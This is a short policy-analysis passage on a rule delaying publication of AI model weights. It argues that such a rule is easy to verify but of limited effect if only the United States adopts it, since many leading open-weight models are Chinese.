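A rule against publishing certain weights too early would also be unusually easy to verify, because publishing is a public act. Inspectors could spot a violation without satellites or special chips, and cheaper training would not make violations harder to see. Inspectors could still miss a theft or a secret transfer. The bigger obstacle is that many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a delay that only the United States required would do little to lengthen the buffer.
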